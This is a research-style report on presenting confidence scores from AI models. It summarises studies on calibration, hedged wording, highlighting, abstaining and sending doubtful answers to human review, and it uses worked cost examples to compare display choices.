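The wording of the warning may have contributed to the distrust. Its example of an overconfident AI was one that gives 90% confidence scores but is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so a reader who took it literally would have discounted the scores too much. The researchers also gave the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which lowered trust. A warning that stated the actual gap might work better.

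### Describing the assistant's record

A display can show how well the assistant has done before, instead of describing the errors in the score. Showing people the assistant's performance on similar cases has improved what they do, and so has feedback on whether its advice was right. Introductions and general warnings have mostly changed what people think of the assistant.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 272 participants in which stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Showing how the system had performed on similar past cases did improve them, especially when the system was confident but wrong. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better, so a survey about understanding would not have detected the improvement.

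This appears to be the study that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Beyond Predictions*. According to *Behzad et al. 2025*, a set of unofficial notes on it, the task was to predict people's incomes, and the researchers trained a second model on the first model's mistakes to identify cases where the first model was likely to be wrong. The notes and the later paper differ on whether stating the overall accuracy helped at all.

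Readers can't use a model's overall accuracy to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. A team could instead show the model's record on similar questions, which varies from one answer to the next. It could take this record from the topic results of its own test, for example "right on 41 of 60 test questions about tax". Readers can then also see how much evidence there is.

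Readers can also learn how much to rely on a model by finding out whether its answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with advice from language models of varying reliability. When participants learned the right answers, they adjusted their reliance to how good the advice had been. Without feedback, they continued to rely heavily on it. In the final trials, which gave no feedback, the advice changed participants' minds 89% of the time when participants had been unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident.

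Even with feedback, reliance fell to about chance level only when people were already very confident in their own answer and had seen that the model was consistently unhelpful. In one experiment, people followed the advice 83% of the time from the first trial, so there was little room for trust to grow. Most products can't provide feedback immediately, because nobody knows the right answer when the user asks. Some can provide it later, for example by showing users which of last month's answers turned out to be wrong.

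Introductions to a system have weaker effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in Britain rated 15 predictions by a system that classifies skin lesions. Each person first saw one of five introductions: no examples, high-confidence examples, low-confidence examples, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration that blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction. Only the introduction with the demonstration reliably affected how closely people's ratings of single predictions matched the system's performance, and only on some measures.

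The ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned which predictions were right. The set of cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched performance, and the introduction explained another 3%. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it can't show whether the demonstration would have led anyone to accept fewer wrong predictions.

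General warnings are even less useful for judging a single answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test of three measures with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people generally trusted health chatbots less, relative to a web search, after specific warnings than after a generic disclaimer. Mechanistic explanations had no significant effect on trust.

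Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) liked reminders to check results but did not find it helpful to read that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how often AI is wrong and exactly how to check its answers. One objected that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Showing the reminder only on doubtful answers partly meets that objection.

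Information about uncertainty doesn't always make people more cautious. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 gig drivers who used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Showing a range instead of a single estimate increased trust, and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. A team that adds a caveat should therefore measure whether people check the model's answers more often.

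### What a wrong score costs

We can calculate the loss from these errors in the invented set of 1,000 answers. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer loses the reader 10 units, checking an answer loses 2.5, and a check always finds the error. Accepting an unchecked answer with a chance p of being right then loses 10 × (1 − p) units on average. That is more than 2.5 when p is below 75%, so the reader should check every answer below that point.

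| What the reader does | Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 280 | 2,800 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Follows the raw score | 100 | 228 | 2,530 |
| Follows the corrected score | 400 | 108 | 2,080 |

Following the raw score leads to a slightly larger total loss than ignoring it and checking everything. The 300 answers marked 80% account for the whole difference of 450 between the raw and the corrected score. Only 60% of them are right, so the reader should check them but doesn't. The answers marked 95% are also overrated, by 13 points, but that error does no harm here because their true accuracy of 82% is still above the cut-off. A team with limited time should therefore correct the scores near the point where readers stop checking.

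Scores that are too low can cost almost as much. If the assistant gave every answer a score below 75%, a reader who followed the scores would check all 1,000 answers at a cost of 2,500, which is 420 more than with the corrected score.

Whether to show the raw score depends on what readers do without it. A reader who checks nothing saves 270 by following it, and a reader who checks everything loses 30. For readers who check a random share of the answers, showing the raw score is better unless they already check more than 90%. On these figures, even a badly inflated score can be better than none for trusting readers, but the calculation ignores later effects, such as the loss of trust that can follow a confident error. Correcting the score saves much more than either showing or hiding the raw one.

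The result can change with the cost of a check. If a check cost 1 instead of 2.5, readers should check every answer scored below 90%. Following the raw score would then cost 1,480 in total, while the corrected score would lead readers to check every answer, at a total cost of 1,000. If a check cost 5, the cut-off would be 50%, and using the corrected score would save only 20 compared with checking nothing. A corrected score can lead readers to check some answers and not others only if the cut-off lies between its lowest and highest values, here 48% and 82%.

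The assumption that a check always finds the error is optimistic. In the logic-question study by Cohen and colleagues, even the best group corrected less than half of the model's errors. If a check costs 2.5 and finds half the errors, it is worthwhile only for answers with less than a 50% chance of being correct. Showing the corrected score would then reduce the total from 2,800 to 2,790, which hardly justifies building a display. Giving readers a better way to check, such as a link to the relevant passage, would help more than any improvement in the percentages.

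### Withholding the score

Withholding the score makes sense when the team has no graded answers on the subject, when the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than readers do unaided, or when readers should check every answer regardless of the score. A contract clause or a drug dose may belong in the last group, because the harm from an error outweighs the effort of checking. In such cases, the display can replace the score with a request to check the answer.

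Readers tend to treat an answer with no sign of doubt as certain, which is the argument against withholding the score. Li and colleagues consider leaving it out but point out that this also gives up the benefits of showing uncertainty. They prefer improving calibration or, where that isn't possible, making readers aware of the miscalibration. However, their second experiment gives little support for making readers aware.

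Findings on whether showing a score is better than showing none are also hard to apply to other systems. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) noted that most studies of displayed confidence used AI systems that were more accurate than the participants. When people and the assistant are about equally accurate, blindly following high scores improves accuracy less, so a team can't assume that the same display will help. The team should use its own questions to compare people who see the score with people who don't.

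If the software withholds scores for only some subjects, it should give the reason. Readers who are used to seeing "60%" on doubtful answers may take a missing score as a good sign. A short note such as "not tested on this subject" avoids that. The software can still use the hidden scores to decide which answers to hold back or review.

### Declining to answer

If the score is too low, an assistant can abstain, meaning that it gives no answer or says it doesn't know. Abstaining is useful when readers would accept a doubtful answer even after seeing its low score. It is also useful when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer and the reader can look elsewhere.

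Suppose that finding an answer without the assistant counts as a loss of 3, slightly more than checking one. If the assistant declines the 400 hypothetical questions whose corrected scores are 60% or 48%, finding those answers adds 1,200 to the reader's loss and the 108 errors among the rest add 1,080, for a total of 2,280. That is 200 more than if the reader saw the corrected scores and checked every doubtful answer, but 520 less than if the reader accepted everything. Declining is better than showing the scores if readers would check fewer than about 72% of the low-scoring answers.

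When an assistant abstains, it also withholds some right answers, here 228 of the 400 it declined to give. If the score poorly separates right answers from wrong ones, a strict accuracy target can make the assistant decline every question, as happened with stated confidence in the test by Alves and Vermeersch.

A team should also find out what users do after the assistant declines to answer. The calculation assumes they find the right answer elsewhere. If they instead guess or ask another assistant that always answers, declining keeps the error out of the product but doesn't prevent it.

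### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Instead of declining to answer, the software can send low-scoring answers to a reviewer before the user sees them. This suits products where users can wait, where reviewers can check answers much better than users can, and where a user's mistake would harm someone else, such as a customer or patient. Users don't need to understand the score, because the software acts on it.

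In the invented set, reviewers would check 400 of the 1,000 answers. If each review costs 2.5 and catches any error, the total cost is 2,080, the same as when readers follow the corrected score perfectly. Compared with readers accepting every answer, review is worthwhile up to a cost of 4.3 per answer. The 600 unreviewed answers would still contain 108 errors, so this arrangement is unsuitable if users can't tolerate an 18% error rate among them.

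Review can also work with a badly calibrated score, provided the score tends to rank wrong answers below correct ones. If reviewers have time for only 100 answers, the software can send them the 100 with the lowest scores, whatever the percentages are. These contain 52 errors, while a random selection of 100 would contain about 28. The team needs calibrated scores to set a cut-off based on costs or to predict how many errors will remain.

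There is little evidence about how professional reviewers behave. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used lay people or crowd workers, and that almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Professional reviewers may overestimate a fluent answer just as other readers do. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own judgment before seeing the advice. A review screen can use the same approach by showing the question and source documents first, and the assistant's answer only after the reviewer has entered their own.

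## Adjusting the number to what the reader already knows

A calibrated score may not be the best number to show, because readers combine it with their own opinion of the answer. A score that is right on average can be too high for the answers a reader feels sure about and too low for the ones they doubt. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that this can keep a sensible reader from making the best decisions, however well calibrated the score is.

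### When a calibrated score misleads

In another invented example, an assistant gives each of 200 answers a confidence score of 70%. Before seeing the score, the reader feels confident about 100 of the answers, of which 50 are right, and doubtful about the other 100, of which 90 are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%, are right. This could happen with questions about popular misconceptions, where a reader trusts the answer that repeats the misconception and doubts the surprising one that is true.

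The table uses the same costs as before: 10 for accepting a wrong answer and 2.5 for a check that always finds the error.

| What the reader does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Accepts when confident, checks when doubtful | 750 |
| Accepts everything | 600 |
| Checks everything | 500 |
| Accepts when doubtful, checks when confident | 350 |

A reader who takes agreement with the score as reassurance follows the first rule, which performs worst. The last rule performs best, but nobody would adopt it without knowing that their own confidence was misleading.

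Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a reader rational if a higher score or greater confidence of the reader's own never makes them less willing to accept the model's answer. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every rational rule for accepting answers does worse than the best possible rule. This holds even if the score is perfectly calibrated and the reader's confidence is a good guide to accuracy overall.

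What these situations lack is human alignment, the property that an answer is at least as likely to be right when both the model's and the reader's confidence are higher. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

maximum alignment error = max [P(correct | h, s) − P(correct | h′, s′)], over all pairs with h ≤ h′ and s ≤ s′

Here h is the reader's confidence before seeing the score, and s is the score. In the example, the score stays at 70%, but accuracy falls from 90% when the reader is doubtful to 50% when the reader is confident. The maximum alignment error is therefore 0.4, although the ECE is 0. The smaller this error, the closer a rational reader can get to the best decisions.

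### Separate corrections for confident and doubtful readers

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose multicalibration as a remedy, which means calibrating the score within several groups at once. Here the groups are levels of reader confidence, whereas the topic corrections described earlier group answers by subject. The software asks for the reader's confidence before it shows the score. For each confidence level, the team sorts the test answers by raw score, divides them into bins of equal size and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin.

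In the example, a confident reader would now see 50% and a doubtful one 90%. A reader who follows the score would check the first 100 answers and accept the others, which costs 350. The AUC for these 200 answers rises from 0.5 to 0.74 because the reader's confidence adds information the original score lacked.

Two readers can see different adjusted scores for the same answer, and both scores can be correct, because each applies to readers with a particular level of confidence in the answer. The adjusted score already includes the reader's opinion, so a doubtful reader who sees 90% and mentally lowers it counts the doubt twice.

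### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people on the effect of alignment. Of these, 302 only supplied data for adjusting the scores, and the others formed four groups of about 100. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red, and stated their confidence that it was red. Then they saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

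In three of the four groups, the AI's confidence was calibrated by design. At each confidence level, half the piles held more red cards than the AI's confidence implied and half held fewer. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. The first group saw a fair sample, and the second saw one that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's confidence. The third saw a misleading sample, with too few red cards when the pile held more than the AI's confidence implied and too many when it held fewer. The fourth group saw the same misleading samples, but the AI's confidence scores were adjusted.

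| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated sample | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Misleading sample | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading sample, adjusted scores | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The least aligned of the three steered groups had the lowest ECE, but its members made the least use of the AI. When their first guess was not the pile's majority colour, they switched to that colour less often than the other two groups did, by at least 15 percentage points. When the first guess was already the majority colour, the better-aligned groups did one or two points worse than the least aligned group.

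This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the groups saw different cards. The AI also disagreed with first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave people more opportunities to correct errors. The theoretical limit on accuracy doesn't explain the result. According to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the best accuracy a rational player could reach hardly differed between the groups, while people's actual accuracy differed more.

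The group with adjusted scores allows a fairer test because it can be compared with people who saw the same kind of cards. The adjustment raised the share of best final guesses by about 0.02, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer bins or more data.

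Two points is a small improvement for the effort. The researchers fitted the adjustment, which used four levels of confidence with five bins each, on about 6,200 rounds from the 260 people who passed the attention checks. They also knew the exact share of red cards in each pile. A team grading answers learns only whether each one was right, so it would need more data to reach the same precision.

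### Showing more confidence than the advice deserves

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately showed people confidence scores that were too high. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then revise their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

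The researchers first used almost 7,900 judgments from 246 people to fit a model of how people respond to advice. One part of it predicts whether someone will change their answer at all, which happened about half the time, and the other predicts by how much. They then searched for the change to the scores that would produce the best final answers according to this model. For the option that the advice favours, the displayed score is

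σ(α · logit(s) + β)

This is the formula for Platt scaling, but the researchers fitted it to people's final answers instead of the accuracy of the advice. β sets the minimum confidence displayed, which is 73% when β = 1. The fitted β was large, so the modified advice never appeared with confidence near 50%.

New participants in the United States were more accurate with the exaggerated scores on nearly all tasks. In Britain, with 50 people per task, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, or 5.2 points overall. The combined gain for the two countries was statistically significant (p = .009).

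The advice was much more accurate than people alone (78 to 90% versus 64 to 73%), so making them follow it more was likely to help. The largest gains came on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. The researchers had described the advice as about 80% accurate, which was too low for those two tasks, and the exaggerated scores may have partly made up for that. In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was only slightly better than the participants, scores that were too high reduced the benefit of the advice.

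Exaggeration of this kind keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't repair misalignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) examined 15,063 earlier judgments on the same four tasks. The city photos, where alignment was best, were the only task on which people with advice discriminated better than the advice alone. On the income task, where the maximum alignment error was 0.30, people with advice only matched the advice alone, with an AUC of 0.80. The tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about this comparison.

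### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Another reason to change a calibrated score is that people don't weigh probabilities in proportion to their size. Prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes the weight of a probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, people weigh a 90% chance as if it were 79% and a 10% chance as if it were 17%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) reversed the formula, so that a calibrated 79% would appear as roughly 90%.

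In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person went through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores, or either of these corrected for probability weighting. A control group saw the corrected numbers with random outcomes.

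Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the predictions, although it cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Adding the correction to the calibrated scores raised the correlation significantly in both experiments, except in comparison with corrected raw scores in the loan experiment. Trust ratings were about the same for all the methods except the random control.

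A closer match between ratings and predictions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Nizri and colleagues measured trust and correlation, not how often people cancelled on wet days or approved loans that borrowers repaid. Their γ also came from an international survey unrelated to weather or loans.

In the invented set of 1,000 answers, readers who weigh scores by this formula would treat the corrected 82% as 70%, which is below the 75% cut-off for accepting an answer unchecked. They would therefore check all 1,000 answers, at a cost of 2,500 instead of 2,080. Displaying 92%, 70% and 53% in place of 82%, 60% and 48% would bring the cost back to 2,080. But 92% is close to the 95% that the assistant displayed before the team corrected it, and the ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.10.

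### Readers' confidence in themselves

How much a person relies on an AI's advice depends partly on the difference between the AI's confidence and their own, according to the review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. If readers misjudge their own accuracy, a team could try to correct their confidence rather than change the score. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) explored this approach in three studies where people predicted incomes from short profiles.

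In the first study, with 94 people, higher expected calibration error in people's confidence in their own predictions correlated with both under-reliance on the AI (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). The second study had 241 people work without AI and compared three ways to improve their calibration. Asking people why they might be wrong helped but was tiring, and letting them bet on their predictions did not reliably help. Feedback on whether they had been right, and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, improved calibration without making the task less pleasant.

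The third study gave this feedback to 57 people before they worked with a calibrated AI and compared them with 60 who had none. The feedback reduced under-reliance and raised final accuracy, but did not significantly change over-reliance. Participants with feedback more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. As a result, they made fewer errors than people without feedback when the AI's confidence was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, but more errors when it was low on right advice or high on wrong advice.

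Some of the improvement may come from practice. The feedback session included 20 extra profiles with their correct answers, and people who went through it were already more accurate before they saw any advice. Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration before trying to improve the reader's.

The score can also change readers' confidence in their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed closer to it after they stopped using the AI, though immediate feedback on correctness weakened the effect. A correction fitted to readers' confidence in the first week may therefore be out of date a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

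### The case for and against deliberate distortion

Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest treating an exaggerated score as a nudge. People may not fully grasp what 70% means, so showing them a different number might lead them to act as they should on a calibrated 70%. The argument has some merit, because a calibrated score is of little use to someone who misreads it. Some evidence also suggests that the effect carries over to other people, since the exaggeration fitted on American data also helped British participants.

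But the fitted behaviour comes from single sessions in which nobody learned which answers were right, whereas users of a product often find out. A reader who notices that answers marked 92% are right only 82% of the time can raise their own cut-off, which cancels the distortion. If the team responds by exaggerating more, readers have even less reason to believe the numbers. The team could keep refitting its model of users, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test how people adapt, and they say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

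This problem affects multicalibration less, because the adjusted number is accurate for the readers who see it. Alignment should also make learning easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyzes how much a learner loses over T decisions relative to the best possible rule. With H levels of reader confidence and B possible scores, this loss can grow at least as fast as √(H · B · T). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to the order of √(H · T · log T), however many scores there are. For example, with four levels of confidence and ten scores, the learner then needs four cut-offs instead of a separate decision for each of 40 combinations.

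To test this, the researchers ran learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and the four tasks with paintings, photos, comments and incomes. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task. Alignment was imperfect in all the data, but accuracy still usually rose with the score at each level of reader confidence. People may learn differently from how these algorithms do.

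The objection that exaggeration misstates the odds is harder to answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user". A distortion that helps one reader can also harm another who has different costs or takes the number literally. In the invented set, if a check costs 1 instead of 2.5, a reader who takes the displayed 92% literally would lose 1,480 instead of 1,000. The uncorrected 95% would lead to the same loss of 1,480.

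Whether to exaggerate or understate a score also depends on the purpose. Exaggerated scores improved joint decisions on Vodrahalli's tasks, while overly cautious ones improved novices' own calibration in the white-blood-cell experiment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* responds to the honesty objection by recommending that designers keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any change made for teaching. None of these experiments tested whether an exaggerated score still helps once readers know it is exaggerated. If readers check too many answers marked 82%, it is safer to keep the 82% and add advice on when checking is worthwhile.

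### The data a designer would need

A team should first find out whether it has an alignment problem. The test recommended earlier, in which readers rate answers before seeing the score, already provides most of the data. The team sorts the ratings into three or four levels and calculates the accuracy of the answers for each combination of level and score. If accuracy rises with both, the ordinary calibrated score is good enough.

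Small groups can make this table misleading. If readers' confidence split the invented set evenly into three levels, each level would contain 200 of the answers marked 95%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but only about 33 of those marked 60%, with a margin of about 17 points. So an apparent reversal in the lowest band could easily be due to chance.

Multicalibration with four levels of reader confidence and five bins has 20 combinations. If answers are spread evenly across them, the team needs 2,000 graded answers to have 100 per combination, and 8,000 to have 400, which is preferable. Having more people rate the same answers helps the team understand readers better, but it isn't a substitute for more answers. The product must also keep asking users how confident they are before it shows the score. Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that careless or inconsistent reports can weaken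 the adjustment.

For a correction based on behaviour, the team needs different records, which should include the reader's first decision, the displayed score, the final decision and the right answer. The data should cover the full range of scores. To correct for probability weighting, the team should estimate γ from its own readers' choices, in cases where the losses from errors and from checking are known. In either case, it should compare the altered score with the plain calibrated one on new readers, over several weeks and with the usual feedback. It should count the wrong answers readers accept and the right ones they reject.

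## Showing the score as a number, a word or a highlight

A team can display the same confidence score as "82%", as "high confidence", as a hedge at the start of the answer or as colour behind parts of the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, carried out the largest comparison of these forms. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all regular users of AI chatbots in the United States.

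### What people take "85% confident" to mean

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. In one version, "85%" appeared under the first reply and "30%" under the second. Some interviewees read the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, which is what a calibrated score means. Others read it as the share of the text that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview.

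These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose a five-sentence answer carries a score of 80%. Someone who reads the score as the share of the text that is correct expects about one wrong sentence and trusts the main point. Someone who reads it as proof that the answer was checked doesn't check further. Only someone who reads it as the chance that the answer is right will expect the main point to be wrong sometimes.

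The survey suggests that people want to know when a chatbot is unsure but seldom ask it. 79% considered this important to know for health advice, and 59% did for everyday questions such as recipes. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did.

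A caption can rule out the wrong readings. For the top band of the invented set of 1,000 answers, where 82% were right, it might read:

> About 8 in 10 answers with this mark were correct in our tests. Some of the others were completely wrong. Nobody has checked this answer.

The first sentence gives the score as a count of answers, so it can't be read as a share of the text or of the source. The second makes clear that the error may affect more than a detail, but the team can include it only if its test found such errors. The third keeps readers from assuming that someone has already checked the answer. For long answers, the team also has to state what it counted as correct, since a grader who fails an answer for one wrong date will get a much lower figure than one who judges only the conclusion.

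Changing only the name of the score is unlikely to change how users respond to it. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes an experiment in which users saw explanations from models that interpret images, with the same quality score shown under different names, including a generic "AI confidence". Accuracy and over-reliance hardly changed, so users seem to have responded to the number and ignored its name. A team should test its full caption by asking readers how many of 100 such answers would be right, whether the whole answer could be wrong, and whether anyone has checked it. It should then test whether readers who understand the caption also check more of the doubtful answers.

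### First impressions of five designs

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, each participant spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One group saw the answer alone. The others also saw a label ("high" or "low" confidence), the same label in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or source icons with a confident or hedged sentence. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

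Readers rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence, with mean ratings of 3.77 and 3.62. Right and wrong answers received the same two mean ratings, so the mark influenced readers as much as everything they could tell from the answer itself. The marks gave no information about correctness in this experiment, because the researchers had put high and low marks on right and wrong answers alike.

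Word labels drew the most initial trust and percentages the least, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen labels would report more trust about 54% of the time. Neither format differed significantly from showing no mark. Percentages may have drawn less trust because "30%" suggests an answer is probably wrong, while "low confidence" leaves this open. Lower trust isn't necessarily a drawback, since half of the answers were wrong.

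Once people knew whether the answer was right, the format no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when the wrong answer had been marked as high-confidence, which may be partly because trust was higher to begin with. But the interviewees reacted in the same way to the idea of a confident error, and one said, "I would probably not use AI again." The interviewees found a low score on a right answer confusing but acceptable.

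Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious scores may be preferable for people seeking information. This follows if the aim is to protect trust, but not if it is to improve decisions. In the photo experiment by Li and colleagues, scores that were too low prevented more corrections than errors. The screenshot experiment can't show whether cautious scores improve decisions, because participants only gave their impressions of one answer. They didn't have to accept or reject it, and they couldn't learn over several answers how reliable the marks were.

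### Hedges at the start of an answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured people's decisions by having 404 participants answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional search assistant, which answered four of the eight questions correctly. Half of the replies began with a hedge in two of these groups, in the first person for one ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

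| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answers correct | Wish to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| Assistant, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Assistant, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| Assistant, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while the effects of impersonal hedges were too small to be significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the first person is better. When asked why the assistant expressed doubt, 21% of participants who saw first-person hedges pointed to the assistant's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. Participants who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

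The people with no assistant did best. An assistant that is wrong half the time misleads people more than it helps them, so almost anything that made people warier would have raised their accuracy. In a product whose answers are mostly right, the same wariness could lead people to reject correct answers.

An exploratory analysis gives a rough idea of where a hedge begins to pay. On replies that were wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. On replies that were right, it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If both kinds of error matter equally, the hedge helps when an answer's chance p of being right satisfies

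8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p

which holds below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong replies and fell from 94.8% to 83.1% on right ones, which puts the limit at about 57%. In the invented set, the first-person hedge would suit the 400 answers whose corrected scores are 60% or 48%, and the impersonal one only the 100 at 48%. These limits rest on eight questions and fewer than 100 people per group, so a team should treat them as a starting point for its own test.

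The same figures suggest that a hedge on one answer affects how people treat others. When the assistant was wrong and gave no hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who never saw a hedge. Occasional hedges may thus work as a general warning. They could also have the opposite effect and lead readers to regard every unhedged answer as safe. That danger did not appear in this short session, but it could develop with longer use.

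### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A single score for a long answer doesn't show the reader which part to check. One remedy is to mark the doubtful parts. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how finely to mark them. Their 192 participants, most of them graduates, answered eight hard medical questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were right. One group saw no scores. A second saw one bar for the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw a heat map with redder backgrounds behind less certain words.

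None of the displays made people more accurate. People answered correctly 65.7% of the time without scores, 61.7% with the bar, 64.6% with the diagram and 64.8% with the heat map, and the differences were not significant. But people who saw the heat map agreed with the model more often than those who saw no scores (73.0% against 67.4%). Since half of the replies were wrong and accuracy did not rise, the extra agreement must have been with wrong replies about as often as with right ones.

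The diagram led people to check less. They clicked a source link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the model's account of its own reasoning as a substitute for outside evidence. People make the same mistake when they read "85%" to mean that the system has already checked, and a more detailed display apparently encourages it. The bar for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement or checking, though people who saw it were slightly less confident in their own answers.

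These results can't be attributed to granularity alone, because the three displays also differed in visual form, and the heat map used token probabilities while the other two used stated confidence. The scores were also poor guides to error, because the researchers deliberately did not correct the overconfidence typical of current models. Amit and colleagues found that scores for single items within an answer were often close to chance at separating right from wrong, so word highlights built today will often reflect noise.

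### What readers prefer

Readers do like colour when the marks are accurate. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 104 IBM employees a question about Beyoncé's films, a source text, and a reply in which about half the information was wrong. Participants then saw six ways of marking how well the reply agreed with the source. The designs coloured everything from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added a numerical score to each part, for either whole phrases or single terms. A second experiment repeated the comparison with another 104 employees and questions on medicine and personnel matters.

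In both experiments, people most liked replies with every phrase coloured. In the second, they ranked numbers attached to single terms last, about level with no marking. They also found replies with these numbers harder to check than plain text, with a mean rating of 3.57 out of 7 against 4.81. The replies in the second experiment contained more terms to mark, 17 or 39 instead of 10, and one participant complained that the numbers made the text difficult to read. Marks on single words may therefore work in a two-line answer but not in a long one.

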